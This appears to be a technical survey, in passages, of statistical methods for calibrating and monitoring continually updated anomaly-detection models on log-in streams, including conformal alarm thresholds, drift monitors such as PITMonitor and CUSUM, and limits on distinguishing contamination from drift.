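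In *Continual Calibration*, Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026) fine-tuned five language models (410 million to 8 billion parameters) on eight sequences of tasks. For each question, a program listed every answer whose probability exceeded a threshold. They had set the threshold on labelled examples so that the list would contain the right answer 90% of the time, and they left it unchanged during fine-tuning.

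By the end of the seven sequences with fixed answer choices, coverage had fallen by an average of 20.6 percentage points and accuracy by 5.4. The paper gives the average ratio between the two losses as about 3.4, although dividing the two averages gives 3.8. In the most extreme case, the coverage of Llama-3 8B fell from 0.92 to 0.61 over five tasks, while its accuracy stayed within three points of its starting value. An alarm that flagged every answer outside the list would have gone from flagging 8% of right answers to flagging 39%.

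A single update can break a model's calibration. After Pythia-1.4B was trained to judge the sentiment of film reviews, its coverage on the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 0.87 to 0.34. Accuracy on that task changed by only two points, but the model had little accuracy to lose, since it had answered only 30% of these three-way questions correctly before the update.

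Coverage can also become too high. On a paraphrase recognition task, the same model's coverage was 0.67 after one update and 0.99 after the next. An alarm based on the list from the later update would rarely go off.

### Why accuracy misses the change

An update can lower coverage without changing accuracy, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks first, while coverage depends on the probability of the right answer wherever it ranks. Suppose the list includes only answers that meet a 5% threshold, and the model gives a wrong answer 88% and the right one 10%. If an update changes these to 96% and 3%, the top answer is still wrong, so accuracy is unchanged, but the right answer is no longer on the list.

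Shihab and colleagues tested this explanation on Pythia-1.4B. For each task and update, they measured the largest gap between the old and new cumulative distributions of scores, where the score is −log p of the right answer. This gap explained 89% of the variance in coverage loss, and the change in accuracy explained 18%. The 89% is partly built in, because coverage at a fixed threshold is one point on the cumulative curve. The 18% is therefore more informative, and it suggests that an operator would learn little about coverage loss from watching accuracy.

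Methods that prevent forgetting do not fully preserve coverage. On the hardest sequence, replaying 5% of the old training data cut Llama-3 8B's accuracy loss from 8.3 points to 1.7, but cut its coverage loss only from 33.1 points to 22.8. The company would need to recalibrate even if its updated model still predicted the December book-closing well.

### Refitting the threshold

Shihab and colleagues then compared several ways to recalibrate the model after that sequence.

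| Method | What the program fits after an update | Coverage lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | Nothing | 33.1 |
| Latest task only | One threshold, from the newest task's examples | 12.8 |
| Temperature scaling | One number per task that softens or sharpens the probabilities | 11.4 |
| Pooled | One threshold, from all tasks' examples together | 5.6 |
| Calibration replay | One threshold per task, from 200 stored examples of each | 1.8 |
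| Large fresh sample | One threshold per task, from 1,000 new examples of each | 1.1 |

Calibration replay stores labelled examples of each task and never trains on them. After each update, the new model rescores the stored examples, and the program sets each task's threshold at the score that covers 90% of that task's examples. This guarantees at least 90% coverage on average if new examples of the task resemble the stored ones, however much the model has changed.

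A pooled threshold guarantees 90% coverage only for the mixture of tasks. Suppose 95% of the company's events come from office staff, with coverage of 91%, and 5% come from the night shift, with 71%. Overall coverage is 90%, but the night shift sets off the alarm nearly three times as often as it should.

Separate thresholds need enough examples in each group. *Grid-Oriented Probabilistic Load Forecasting for AI Data Centers* (2026) corrects its forecasts separately for each type of workload, using errors from the last 14 days. If fewer than 200 of those errors match the current type, it uses all recent errors instead. That rule would fail at the company's December book-closing, because the last 14 days would contain almost none of it. Stored events from the previous December would work better.

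The company also needs more than 200 examples per group, because its alarm flags only 1% of events. With 200, the threshold depends on the two most extreme examples, and the actual false-alarm rate typically lies between 0.3% and 1.7%, a much wider range than with the 999-event reserve.

Scores from before an update can't be used with the updated model. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) points out that methods which leave earlier scores unrevised adapt slowly. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which controls false alarms for classifiers that block actions, gives a safe procedure in which the company freezes the updated model, collects fresh legitimate examples, scores them, recomputes the ranks and only then deploys. If ordinary behaviour hasn't changed, the company can rescore its existing reserve instead of collecting new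 events, because no version of the model has trained on that reserve.

*Calibration of Continual Learning Models*, an earlier study of image classifiers by Li, Piccoli and colleagues, shows why the correction should stay outside the model. The researchers trained a classifier on 100 kinds of image in ten stages, replaying some old images each time. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 38 percentage points. Temperature scaling on the newest images reduced the gap to 24 points, and using stored images from earlier stages as well reduced it to 15.

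However, accuracy fell from 40% to 15% in that last case. Temperature scaling cannot change which answer ranks first, so the drop must have come from later training, which continued at the altered temperature. The company should leave its trained weights unchanged and fit a new correction on top of them after each update.

### Measuring coverage without labels

These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, and every calibration example had a label. A log-in stream has no labels marking which events are intrusions, but in next-event prediction the next event is the label. The company can list the most probable next events until their probabilities add up to 90%, then check how often the actual event is on the list. With 10,000 independent events a day, sampling error would be about 0.3 percentage points, so a fall in coverage from 90% to 89% would usually show within a day.

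Classifiers that adapt to unlabelled images lack this check. *Respect Your Zero-Shot Uncertainty* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) looked only at images for which adaptation left the top answer unchanged. Four adaptation methods raised average confidence on these images by 9 to 30 points, and calibration error rose by 9 to 20 points. In *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), calibration error tripled as a classifier trained itself to be more confident on noisy images.

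The company has to score each event before the model trains on it, or coverage will look better than it is. Cheng, Liang and Barber (2026), in *Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training*, use this rule in a method that needs no separate reserve. The program compares a new event with each past event, using the model that was current when that past event arrived. The new event's p-value is roughly the share of past events that looked at least as anomalous in these comparisons.

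If the stream's distribution is stable, an alarm set at 1% then flags at most 2% of events on average, whatever the training process. If the model also settles, the rate approaches 1%. The guarantee does not hold if the distribution drifts, even slightly. After a year of nightly updates, the company would also have to keep and run 365 versions of the model.

Old versions of the model would not keep an intruder's events looking unusual for long either. Suppose five of 200 nightly versions have learned the payroll copying and rank a copy in the middle of ordinary events. Even if the other 195 rank it as more anomalous than everything else, its p-value across all 200 is about 1.25%, which is too high to trigger the 1% alarm.

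### Density-level calibration

Raw probabilities are hard to compare between employees. If a developer's next event is equally likely to involve any of 1,000 files, each file has a probability of only 0.1%, but an event involving any one of them would be normal. For a clerk who nearly always opens the same three files, an event with a probability of 0.1% is unusual.

The density-level score corrects for this by measuring the share of the model's own samples that are less probable than the event that occurred. A score of 0.5% means that only one sample in 200 is less probable than the event. The model is calibrated at the density level if the scores of real events are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so that 1% of events score below 1%. When many events are equally probable, as with the developer's files, the calibration check breaks ties at random. An alarm can instead count all tied samples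 towards the score, which gives each of those files a score of 100%.

*Multivariate Latent Recalibration for Conditional Normalizing Flows* (Dheur and Ben Taieb, 2025) describes this property as the PIT applied to the model's own density. Unlike the ordinary PIT, this version works for log-in records, which have no natural order. *Fast and Scalable Score-Based Kernel Calibration Tests* (2025) proves that a fully calibrated model has the right coverage for every set of its most probable outcomes.

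For a normal curve, the score is the share of samples farther from the mean than the observed value, and values more than 2.58 standard deviations away score below 1%. If an update leaves the curve too narrow, so that the standard deviation of real transfers is 25% larger than the model's, 3.9% of them score below 1%. To flag 1% again, the company has to lower the cut-off from 1% to about 0.13%.

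Estimating such a small share takes many samples. With 10,000 samples, only about 13 would fall below the cut-off, which leaves an error of nearly 30% in the estimate. If the model lists a probability for every possible next event, the program can skip sampling and add up all the probabilities lower than that of the event that occurred.

For normalizing flows, Dheur and Ben Taieb correct the density itself as well as the cut-off. A flow maps each event to a point in a base distribution, and if the flow is right, the distances of these points from the centre should follow a known distribution. With a two-dimensional standard normal base, half the points should lie within 1.18 of the centre. If half the calibration events lie within 1.5 instead, the method stretches the base distribution so that its median distance becomes 1.5, and it makes the same correction at every other quantile. The program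 can still compute the corrected density for any event. On 29 tabular datasets and one image dataset, this consistently improved both the calibration of these distances and the log loss.

A model can be calibrated at the density level and still give wrong probabilities for individual events. Suppose it gives each of ten files a 0.1% probability of being opened, but staff open one of them 1% of the time and never touch the others. All ten probabilities are wrong, but the scores are still spread evenly because the group's total is right. The company should also track the log loss and compare predictions for particular kinds of event with how often those events happen.

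### Adjusting the alarm after every event

Refitting the threshold after each update leaves it fixed until the next one. Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021) introduced in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjusts it after every event. The program flags an event if its conformal p-value is no higher than a working level α, and then updates that level:

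α ← α + γ(target − error)

The error is 1 if the program flagged the event and 0 if it didn't, and γ is the step size. With a 1% target and γ = 0.005, each flagged event lowers α by 0.00495 and each unflagged event raises it by 0.00005. These changes cancel out when the program flags one event in 100.

The method comes with a guarantee for any sequence of events. Over T events, the share flagged differs from the target by at most

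(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

where α₁ is the starting level. The proof is short. If α falls below zero, the program flags nothing, so α can only rise; if it exceeds 1, the program flags everything, so α can only fall. The level therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Its total movement is γ times the accumulated difference between the target and the errors, so that difference cannot grow without limit.

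With a starting value of α₁ = 0.01, the bound for the company's first 10,000 events is 0.995/50 = 0.0199, so the alarm could flag anywhere from 0 to 299 of them (2.99%). After 300,000 events, the bound is 0.00066, so the alarm must have flagged between 0.93% and 1.07% of them.

Gibbs and Candès tested the method with a coverage target of 90%. They predicted the volatility of share prices and county vote totals in the 2020 US presidential election, with counties arriving in order of time zone. With a fixed level, coverage fell during the 2008 financial crisis for one company's shares, and at changes of time zone in the election. With the adaptive level, coverage stayed near 90% and varied no more than independent events would. However, coverage swung much more widely when the score measured volatility errors in absolute terms instead of relative to the forecast.

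Those tests used γ = 0.005, which is a large step for a 1% alarm. Suppose the payroll intruder's 20 copies arrive one after another, and each is more anomalous than all 999 events in the reserve. Each copy then has the lowest possible p-value, 0.1%. The first two raise alarms, which lowers α from 1% to 0.01%. It takes 18 events without an alarm for α to rise back to 0.1%, so the other 18 copies raise no alarm.

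A step a tenth as large would flag 19 of the 20, but it would widen the bound for a day's 10,000 events to almost 20 percentage points. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) presents a successor method that adapts to changes in the size of the shift, so the operator does not have to know that size in advance.

α keeps fluctuating even if behaviour never changes. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows that this is partly a result of requiring a strict long-run guarantee. A perfectly set alarm that checks 10,000 independent events a day might flag 100 on average, but the daily number would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 10. To hold the running total much closer to its target than chance allows, a program must sometimes raise or suppress alarms just to correct the count.

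Their alternative uses an ordinary conformal threshold and overrides it only when the running total is about to leave an allowed band. If the band extends half the square root of the number of events on either side of the expected total, the total after 10,000 events must lie between 50 and 150, so chance alone would rarely trigger an override. On simulated stable data, this method stayed closer to the ideal threshold than adaptive conformal inference did, with the same long-run guarantee.

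### At most 20% of the contamination

A guarantee about the share of events flagged does not determine which events are flagged. An alarm that flagged every hundredth event, regardless of what happened, would meet the 1% target exactly. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses this kind of rule as a baseline, alternating between prediction sets that contain everything and sets that contain nothing. *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (2026) notes that correct long-run coverage does not ensure correct coverage at any particular time.

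Because the guarantee holds for any sequence, it also holds while the model is learning from contaminated data. Suppose a stolen service account produces 500 of the company's 10,000 daily events, or 5%. If the alarm flags the most anomalous 1% of all events, it flags 100. Even if all 100 are the intruder's, the intruder's other 400 events go unflagged, so the alarm catches at most 20% of the contamination. Calibrating the model better to the stream cannot raise that limit.

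The same arithmetic gives a limit of 50% when contamination makes up 2% of events, and 10% when it makes up 10%. The payroll intruder's 20 copies are 0.2% of events, so 100 alarms could cover all of them.

A threshold set on ordinary events has no such limit. If all 500 of the service account's events were extreme enough, it would flag them all, along with about 95 of the 9,500 ordinary events. Analysts would see about 595 alarms and know that something had changed. Adaptive conformal inference would respond to the same surge by lowering α until the total returned to about 100 a day. If the intruder's events were still the most anomalous, the false-alarm rate would be zero, but about 400 of the intruder's events would go unflagged.

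The detection rate can fall much further as the model learns. If the intruder's events became as probable as everyone else's, the alarm would flag about 1% of them, or 5 of the 500. The share of all events flagged would stay at 1%. Recalibrating against a stored sample that contains the intruder's events also weakens the alarm, as Bashari and colleagues found for contaminated reserves.

Raising the target to 6% would allow for the intruder's events, but the company could choose that figure only if it knew how much contamination to expect. Correcting the threshold for an unknown amount requires distinguishing contamination from harmless drift, which is not always possible from the stream alone.

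The company can do the two kinds of calibration separately, fitting the model's probabilities to recent events and setting the alarm threshold on events that analysts have cleared. If it still wants a threshold that adapts continuously, it can count only false alarms as errors and leave confirmed intrusions out of the update. In the service-account example, 95 false alarms among 9,500 ordinary events is exactly 1%, so α would stay the same and the alarm would keep flagging all 500 intrusions. Analysts would have to judge only the flagged events, but there would be 595 of them in a day.

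Their verdicts would arrive late, and some would be wrong. *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) proves a bound for delayed feedback in a closely related method. Under that bound, a one-day delay could add about 3.3 percentage points to the possible error over a month of 300,000 events, and less over longer periods.

Wrong verdicts do more lasting harm. In *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback*, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2026) prove a bound that accounts for false reports. If 1% of reports wrongly record an error, the bound widens by about two percentage points, which is twice the company's target, and more data does not reduce this widening. In their image-classification test, random mistakes in the reports made the prediction sets too large. An alarm with the same fault would go off too rarely, because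 each report that wrongly records a false alarm lowers α.

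## Monitoring for drift without constant false alarms

Recalibration corrects the model's probabilities at one moment, but behaviour can change again the next day. The alarm described so far checks only single events, so the company also needs a monitor that keeps testing whether the model still fits the stream.

### Why repeated tests mislead

Suppose the company tests every day whether that day's PIT values are uniform, and investigates whenever the p-value is below 5%. A perfectly stable model fails this test on one day in twenty, which is about 18 false alarms a year. The chance of a year without any is less than one in 100 million.

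Testing all the data since release at each check also raises the chance of a false alarm, but more slowly, because successive checks share most of their data. In simulations of a test for medical risk models, *[EDGE] A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026) found that ten checks at the 5% level produced a false alarm 21% of the time. Using the 0.5% level for each check cut this to 3.0%, but the operator must then fix the number of checks in advance.

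*Who Drifted* (2026) measured false alarms in systems where one language model judges another's output. On streams with no drift, a common rolling test raised false alarms in 75% of runs on one dataset and 67% on another. The rate was 3% for an e-process, a running measure of evidence that stays valid however often someone checks it.

Large samples cause a different problem. With enough data, a test rejects any imperfect model, as *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2026) describes. If real transfers vary 3% more than the model predicts, a day's 10,000 events put the test statistic about 4.2 standard errors from zero, even though the 1% alarm would still flag only about 1.2% of ordinary events. The paper proposes a tolerance band, so that a model fails only if its coverage misses the target by more than a chosen margin, typically 1 to 5 percentage points.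 The company would need a narrower margin, because one percentage point is as large as its whole false-alarm target.

Valentin also proposes tests that reject only predictions that are too narrow. For a robot near a cliff, an interval that is too wide only leads to extra caution. The company has to test in both directions, because a model that predicts too much variation would rate an intruder's unusual transfers as ordinary.

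### A bet against stability

An e-process works like a gambler's balance. The program starts with one unit and repeatedly bets that calibration has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets break even or lose on average, so the expected balance never exceeds 1. Ville's inequality then guarantees at most a 5% chance that the balance ever reaches 20, however long the company monitors it.

Farran's PITMonitor applies this to PIT values. It first ranks each new PIT value among all those so far. If the values always come from the same distribution, the new one is equally likely to take any rank. For the t-th value, with rank R, the program computes

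p = (R − 1 + V)/t

where V is a random number between 0 and 1 that smooths out the steps between ranks. Under stable calibration, p is uniform between 0 and 1.

Next, the program bets on where p will fall. It divides the range into B equal bins and counts how many earlier values fell in each, starting every count at one. The payoff is

e = B × (count in the bin where p falls) / (total count)

With ten bins and a total count of 100, a bin with a count of 25 has a payoff of 2.5, and one with a count of 5 has a payoff of 0.5. If p is uniform, the average payoff is exactly 1. If calibration has changed, new values of p fall in some bins more often than in others. As the counts come to reflect this, the average payoff rises above 1.

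Multiplying the payoffs gives the balance. Since nobody knows when a change will come, the program adds a small new stake before each bet:

M ← e × (M + 1/(t(t + 1)))

The stakes add up to one unit over an unlimited stream, so the guarantee still holds. The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

Later stakes are much smaller. After a month, or 300,000 events, a new stake is about one 90-billionth of a unit and has to grow by a factor of 1.8 trillion to reach 20. On a log scale, that takes about nine times as much evidence as turning one unit into 20.

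### How quickly it reacts

Farran tested the monitor on a synthetic prediction problem with 10,000 streams, each with 2,500 events before a change and 2,500 after. The predictions came from a neural network that was well calibrated before the change. The monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others (96.2%).

| Type of change | PITMonitor's average delay, in events | ADWIN's average delay, in events |
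|---|---|---|
| Sudden, affecting all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, affecting all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Local, spreading in three steps | 1,919 | 115 |

ADWIN, an established drift detector that adjusts the length of its comparison window, was faster and raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams. But its guarantee covers a single window, so the rate may be higher on longer streams. At their default settings, four of the other six detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams.

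The slow response to local change matters for the company because one department may change its habits while the others don't. Ten departments could each have their own monitor. To keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5%, each monitor would be allowed a 0.5% chance and would raise an alarm at 200 instead of 20.

PITMonitor also estimates when a change began, and an analyst could compare that estimate with the date of a server move. For the two changes that affected all inputs, the average errors were 1.2 and 6.8 events. For the local change, the average error was 1,839 events, because the method tends to pick the largest step instead of the first.

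The signal also fades, because each new PIT value joins the set that later values are ranked against. Suppose PIT values are uniform before a change and all lie in the upper half afterwards. At first, every new value ranks in the top 50%. Once the set holds as many values from after the change as from before, new values are spread over the top 75%. Once it holds nine times as many, they are spread over the top 95%. The ranks then look almost uniform, although calibration is as bad as it was right after the change. If the balance has not reached the threshold by then, it may never do so. Farran suggests using fewer bins or resetting the counts periodically.

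### Testing for a chosen error

A bet against a fixed target does not fade in this way. Valentin describes one for coverage, and the same construction works for the company's 1% alarm if the threshold is fixed, but it would find nothing if the threshold adapted to hold the rate at 1%. To test whether the rate has doubled, the program multiplies the balance by 2 for each flagged event and by 0.98/0.99 for each unflagged event. If the rate really is 2%, the balance typically reaches 20 after about 770 events, which is less than two hours at the company.

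However, a fixed target does not guarantee that the monitor will detect drift. Valentin used such a bet to monitor a simulated robot's estimate of its own position, which did not account for a steady drift in its movement. With the strongest drift, the monitor raised an alarm within 500 steps in only 9 of 20 runs.

Franck, Driscoll and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts*, use an older tool from factory quality control, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart. Their version works on yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether an employee's next event involves a payroll file. The operator chooses an error worth detecting, for example that the true odds are twice what the model states. For each outcome, the program computes W, the logarithm of the outcome's probability under that error divided by its probability under the model, and updates a running score:

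S ← max(0, S + W)

If the model assigns a 3% probability to the next event involving a payroll file, doubling the odds raises that to 5.8%. The score S then rises by 0.66 if the event involves a payroll file and falls by 0.03 if it doesn't. Because S never drops below zero, a long quiet period doesn't delay detection of a later change, though it can with PITMonitor.

PITMonitor limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, while the CUSUM chart fixes the chance at each step, using limits set from simulated outcomes, so false alarms continue at a known rate. With a chance of 0.5% per step, Franck and colleagues measured an average of 205 to 234 steps between false alarms. A company that updated the chart once a day would get about two false alarms a year. After the odds doubled, the chart took an average of 37 steps to raise an alarm with one outcome per step and 20 with three.

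They also tested it on an image classifier that separated vehicles from animals. They trained and calibrated the classifier without images of birds or planes, then switched to a stream in which half the images showed one or the other. The chart reacted 33 images after the switch. Of four charts, each designed to detect a different error, only two reacted, so an operator who cannot predict the error should run several.

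A harmless change in the overall rate of an outcome can also set off a monitor. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) avoids this for loan-risk models by taking each month's number of defaults as given and testing only whether the model still identifies which loans default. The company could likewise take each day's number of failed log-ins as given and test whether the model still predicts which users have them.

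### Events that fit no known regime

These monitors measure how well probabilities match outcomes over many events, so a few very strange events may hardly affect them. Asadi proposes a statistic for that case, the unexplained mass. It uses a Gaussian mixture fitted to ordinary data, in which each Gaussian represents one regime. The unexplained mass is the share of events in a recent window that lie too far from every regime. Distance is the number of standard deviations from a regime's centre, adjusted for the regime's shape.

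A traditional cut-off of three standard deviations fails when records have many variables, because an ordinary point deviates a little in every variable and the deviations add up. With d variables, its typical distance from the centre is about √d standard deviations, which is 3 with nine variables and 8 with 64. When d is large, almost every ordinary event counts as unexplained, and the statistic cannot separate clean windows from contaminated ones. On two datasets with 36 and 64 variables, the statistic's AUROC was 0.50, which is chance level.

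Asadi instead sets the distance cut-off so that 99% of points from a correct regime would fall within it. This cut-off is the square root of the 99th percentile of a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, about 4.1 for six variables and 9.7 for 64. With 10% contamination, AUROC rose from 0.50 to 1.00 on the first dataset and 0.89 on the second.

The statistic's main advantage is in detecting rare contamination. Asadi tested it on windows of up to 500 events from seven public datasets. At 2% contamination, or ten unwanted events in 500, the statistic's mean AUROC was 0.86. The best of eight other methods that do not use the fitted mixture reached 0.73. Many of these methods compare the whole window with a reference sample, and ten events hardly change that comparison. But a clean window should contain only about five unexplained events, so ten more are easy to detect.

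The average of −log p over the window, computed with the same mixture, also reached 0.86. The advantage at 2% therefore comes from scoring each event with a model of normal behaviour and does not require the regimes. The regimes helped more on the 64-variable dataset at 10% contamination, where the average of −log p reached only 0.55. They also show an analyst which regime an event is closest to and how far away it is.

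The payroll intruder is easier to detect in a short window that covers the intrusion. In a full day of 10,000 events, about 100 ordinary ones would be unexplained, with a standard deviation of about 10, so the intruder's 20 could be mistaken for chance variation. If only 100 events occur between two and three in the morning, about one would be unexplained on a normal night, and the intruder's 20 would stand out.

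Unexplained mass cannot detect a change in the mix of known regimes. Asadi built windows from ordinary events only but included more from the most common regimes. On the three datasets where this added almost no outliers, unexplained mass had AUROCs of 0.47, 0.17 and 0.01. Values below 0.5 mean that the changed windows contained fewer unexplained events than the normal ones. The average of −log p had an AUROC near zero on all three because common events are more probable. Maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares similarities between events within and across two samples, had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on all seven datasets.

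If night-shift log-ins at the company rose from 5% to 20% of the total, each log-in would still fit the night-shift regime. To detect the change, the company would also have to count the events in each regime or run a test that compares whole samples.

### When the live model has followed the contamination

If the model keeps learning, all these monitors can miss contamination that it has absorbed when they use only the live model. Once the live model has learned the payroll intruder's routine, its PIT values look normal. In a mixture, the copies may acquire a regime of their own, which lowers the unexplained mass.

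A successful update can also trigger an alarm, because PITMonitor reacts to any change in the PIT values, including an improvement. Restarting the monitor after each nightly update would avoid this, but keeping the yearly chance of a false alarm at 5% would then require a threshold of 7,300. Each restart would also erase the evidence of slow drift.

The company can run the same monitors on a frozen snapshot that scores the stream in parallel. Any change in the snapshot's calibration must come from the stream or the way the company records it. Comparing the snapshot with the learning model gives the four cases in the table below. They are derived from how the two models work and assume that the snapshot was calibrated at release, but they have not been tested as a protocol.

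| Live model | Frozen snapshot | What this suggests | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | Calibrated | Behaviour has changed little, at least in the kinds of event the company checks | Keep learning, and test the alarm on events known to be unwanted |
| Calibrated | Not calibrated | Behaviour has changed and the live model has followed it, whether the change was drift or contamination | Pause learning and examine the events whose probability has risen most |
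| Not calibrated | Calibrated | An update has damaged the live model, for example through forgetting | Stop updating, recalibrate or return to the snapshot, and inspect the latest training data |
| Not calibrated | Not calibrated | Behaviour has changed faster than the live model can follow, or the log format has changed | Check the logging first, then whether the live model's errors are shrinking |

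A monitor on the live model alone would miss the second case. That case does not prove contamination, because a move to a new document server would look the same, and the stream may not contain the labels needed to tell the two apart.

If the live model's scores on the frozen reserve change, the model must have changed, because the events in the reserve stay the same. *Who Drifted* similarly uses fixed "anchor" examples to tell whether a change in test results comes from the AI system or from the model that judges it.

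Overall calibration is too coarse to reveal the payroll intruder, because both models could still look calibrated despite the 20 copies. Comparing their probabilities directly is more sensitive, since the live model gives another copy 9,500 times the probability that the snapshot does. This difference hardly changes the day's average log loss, but if the program sorts the day's events by the ratio of the two probabilities, the copies will be at or near the top.

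The ratios can also form an e-process. If the snapshot's probabilities are right and the live model makes each prediction before the event arrives, the ratio of the live model's probability to the snapshot's is at most 1 on average, so the product of the ratios is a valid balance. If the product covered all events, small, harmless changes would soon push it to 20, because no snapshot stays exactly right. The company could instead multiply only the ratios for events that directly follow a night-time payroll access. A single copy would then be enough to raise an alarm, but only for a kind of event that someone had thought to list.

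The closest tested method, from *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025), uses a continually adapting model's own uncertainty to estimate its error without labels. It raises an alarm when that error clearly exceeds the original model's. This is useful for detecting a collapsed model, but it might not detect the payroll case, in which the live model becomes more certain and predicts the stream better.

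### When unfamiliar events look probable

A frozen snapshot can also miss contamination, because a density model may give unfamiliar data a high probability without having learned from it. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained a normalizing flow on small photographs of animals and vehicles and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. The flow needed an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value for new images of animals and vehicles but only 2.39 for house numbers, and fewer bits mean a higher density. With 3,072 values per image, the difference is about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of deep generative model also gave house numbers the higher density. A flow trained on house numbers, however, did not give a higher density to animals and vehicles.

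House numbers are simpler images, and *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that density tends to fall as images become more complex. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, explain this with a formula from earlier work. Let P be the familiar data, Q the unfamiliar data and M the model. The average log probability of P minus that of Q is

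KL(Q‖M) − KL(P‖M) + H(Q) − H(P)

where KL measures how badly the model fits each kind of data, and H is entropy, a measure of how varied the data are. A good model makes KL(P‖M) close to zero. But if Q is much less varied than P, the entropy terms can make the total negative, and the unfamiliar data then look more probable.

The same can happen with log-ins. Suppose 97% of log-ins succeed and the model has learned this rate. A script with a stolen password then logs in successfully 1,000 times in a row. Its average log loss is 0.030, against 0.135 for ordinary log-ins, so the script would look more normal than usual on a score based on low probability. Yet the chance that 1,000 ordinary log-ins would all succeed is about 6 in 100 trillion.

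*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) therefore tests whether the average log probability is unusually high or unusually low. The script's average is more than five standard errors below the normal value, so this test would flag it. *Detecting Anomalous Event Sequences with Temporal Point Processes* (Shchur, Türkmen and colleagues, 2021) tests whether the timing of a series of events fits the model's distribution, and proposes a new statistic because the popular ones miss some departures from it.

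Typicality is not a complete solution. Le Lan and Dinh showed that continuous data can always be rescaled to make the density the same everywhere, and then neither low density nor typicality can identify an anomaly. An intruder could also make the script look typical by adding about 30 failed log-ins.

Kim and Yoon add random noise to each image before the flow scores it, with more noise for images that are less similar to a stored set of familiar ones. This corrected the ordering on ten pairs of datasets. The method worked about as well when the flow received only the noise, which suggests that most of the improvement came from the comparison with stored images. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still describes density models as weaker at this task than detectors built for it.

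The evidence is more encouraging for data in tables, which are closer to behaviour records. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, compared a simple flow with 13 other detectors on 47 tabular datasets. The flow had the highest average AUROC, 0.86, and the failure seen with images was rare. They attribute this to tabular data having fewer variables, usually under 100, and weaker correlations between them. They count a failure only when most other detectors do clearly better, which leaves out datasets that are hard for every method. On one such dataset, the flow and most of the other detectors had AUROCs below 0.5.

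A single log-in has few variables and resembles these tables, so its probability is a reasonable anomaly score. A whole session or a month of activity has far more variables, and its total probability can mislead in the same way as an image's. The company should score events one at a time and flag longer sequences whose average log loss is unusually low or high.

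## Telling harmless change from contamination

When a frozen snapshot loses calibration and the live model does not, the company can tell that behaviour has changed, but not whether the model should learn the change. Suppose a payroll clerk's account starts copying 20 files every night at 2 a.m. An intruder may have stolen the password, or the clerk may have set up a legitimate backup. If both would produce the same log lines, no statistic computed from the log can distinguish them.

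### Two worlds with the same stream

Balachandran proves that this problem limits how much a detector can catch. The proof uses two worlds with the same reserve of old ordinary events and the same threshold, which 10% of ordinary events used to exceed. In the drift world, there is no contamination, but ordinary behaviour has changed and more events now exceed the threshold. In the contamination world, ordinary behaviour is unchanged, but 5% of events are unwanted, and these have the same score distribution as the most anomalous 10% of ordinary events.

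Suppose 10,000 events arrive in a day. In the contamination world, 9,500 are ordinary and 500 are unwanted. Of these, 950 ordinary events and all 500 unwanted events exceed the old threshold, for a total of 1,450. In the drift world, 1,450 events also exceed the threshold, with the same spread of scores, but all of them are ordinary. A drift statistic such as Asadi's unexplained mass, or any rule that uses only the stream and the old reserve, would give the same result in both worlds.

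Suppose the company wants a false-alarm rate of at most 10% in either world. In the drift world every alarm is false, so the rule can flag at most 1,000 of the 1,450 events. The same rule then flags 1,000 of the 1,450 in the contamination world. Above the threshold, unwanted and ordinary events have the same distribution of scores, so the rule catches the same fraction of each, which is 69%. It misses 155 of the 500 unwanted events. For a false-alarm target α and a contaminated share s, the most it can catch is

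α / (s + α(1 − s))

With α = 0.10 and s = 0.05, this is 0.10/0.145, or 0.69. If the company knew it was in the contamination world, it could keep the old threshold and catch all 500 with a false-alarm rate of exactly 10%.

| Contaminated share | Most it can catch, 10% target | Most it can catch, 1% target |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 98% | 83% |
| 1% | 92% | 50% |
| 5% | 69% | 17% |
| 10% | 53% | 9% |

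More data does not raise the ceiling, because the two streams stay identical however long they run. In the example, a rule that flags the top 10% of the stream reaches the ceiling with enough data, catching exactly 69%.

The theorem assumes that scores are continuous, that the company has no labels or other outside information, and that the unwanted events imitate the ordinary tail perfectly. If real contamination stands out more, as it may, a detector can catch more than the ceiling. Under the theorem's assumptions, though, a rule that catches more than 69% in the contamination world must exceed the 10% false-alarm target in the matching drift world. The theorem does not imply that the two worlds are equally likely. The company may have good reason to think that ordinary behaviour could not have drifted that way, but that reason has to come from outside the stream.

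Contamination can be even harder to catch if it more closely resembles typical events. Balachandran tested this by moving each outlier part of the way towards the most similar ordinary event in the reserve. The gated detector's detection rate fell from 62% to 22% when outliers moved a quarter of the way, and to 4% when they moved halfway. Its false-alarm rate fell slightly, so an operator watching that rate would have seen nothing wrong.

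### What drift detection can establish

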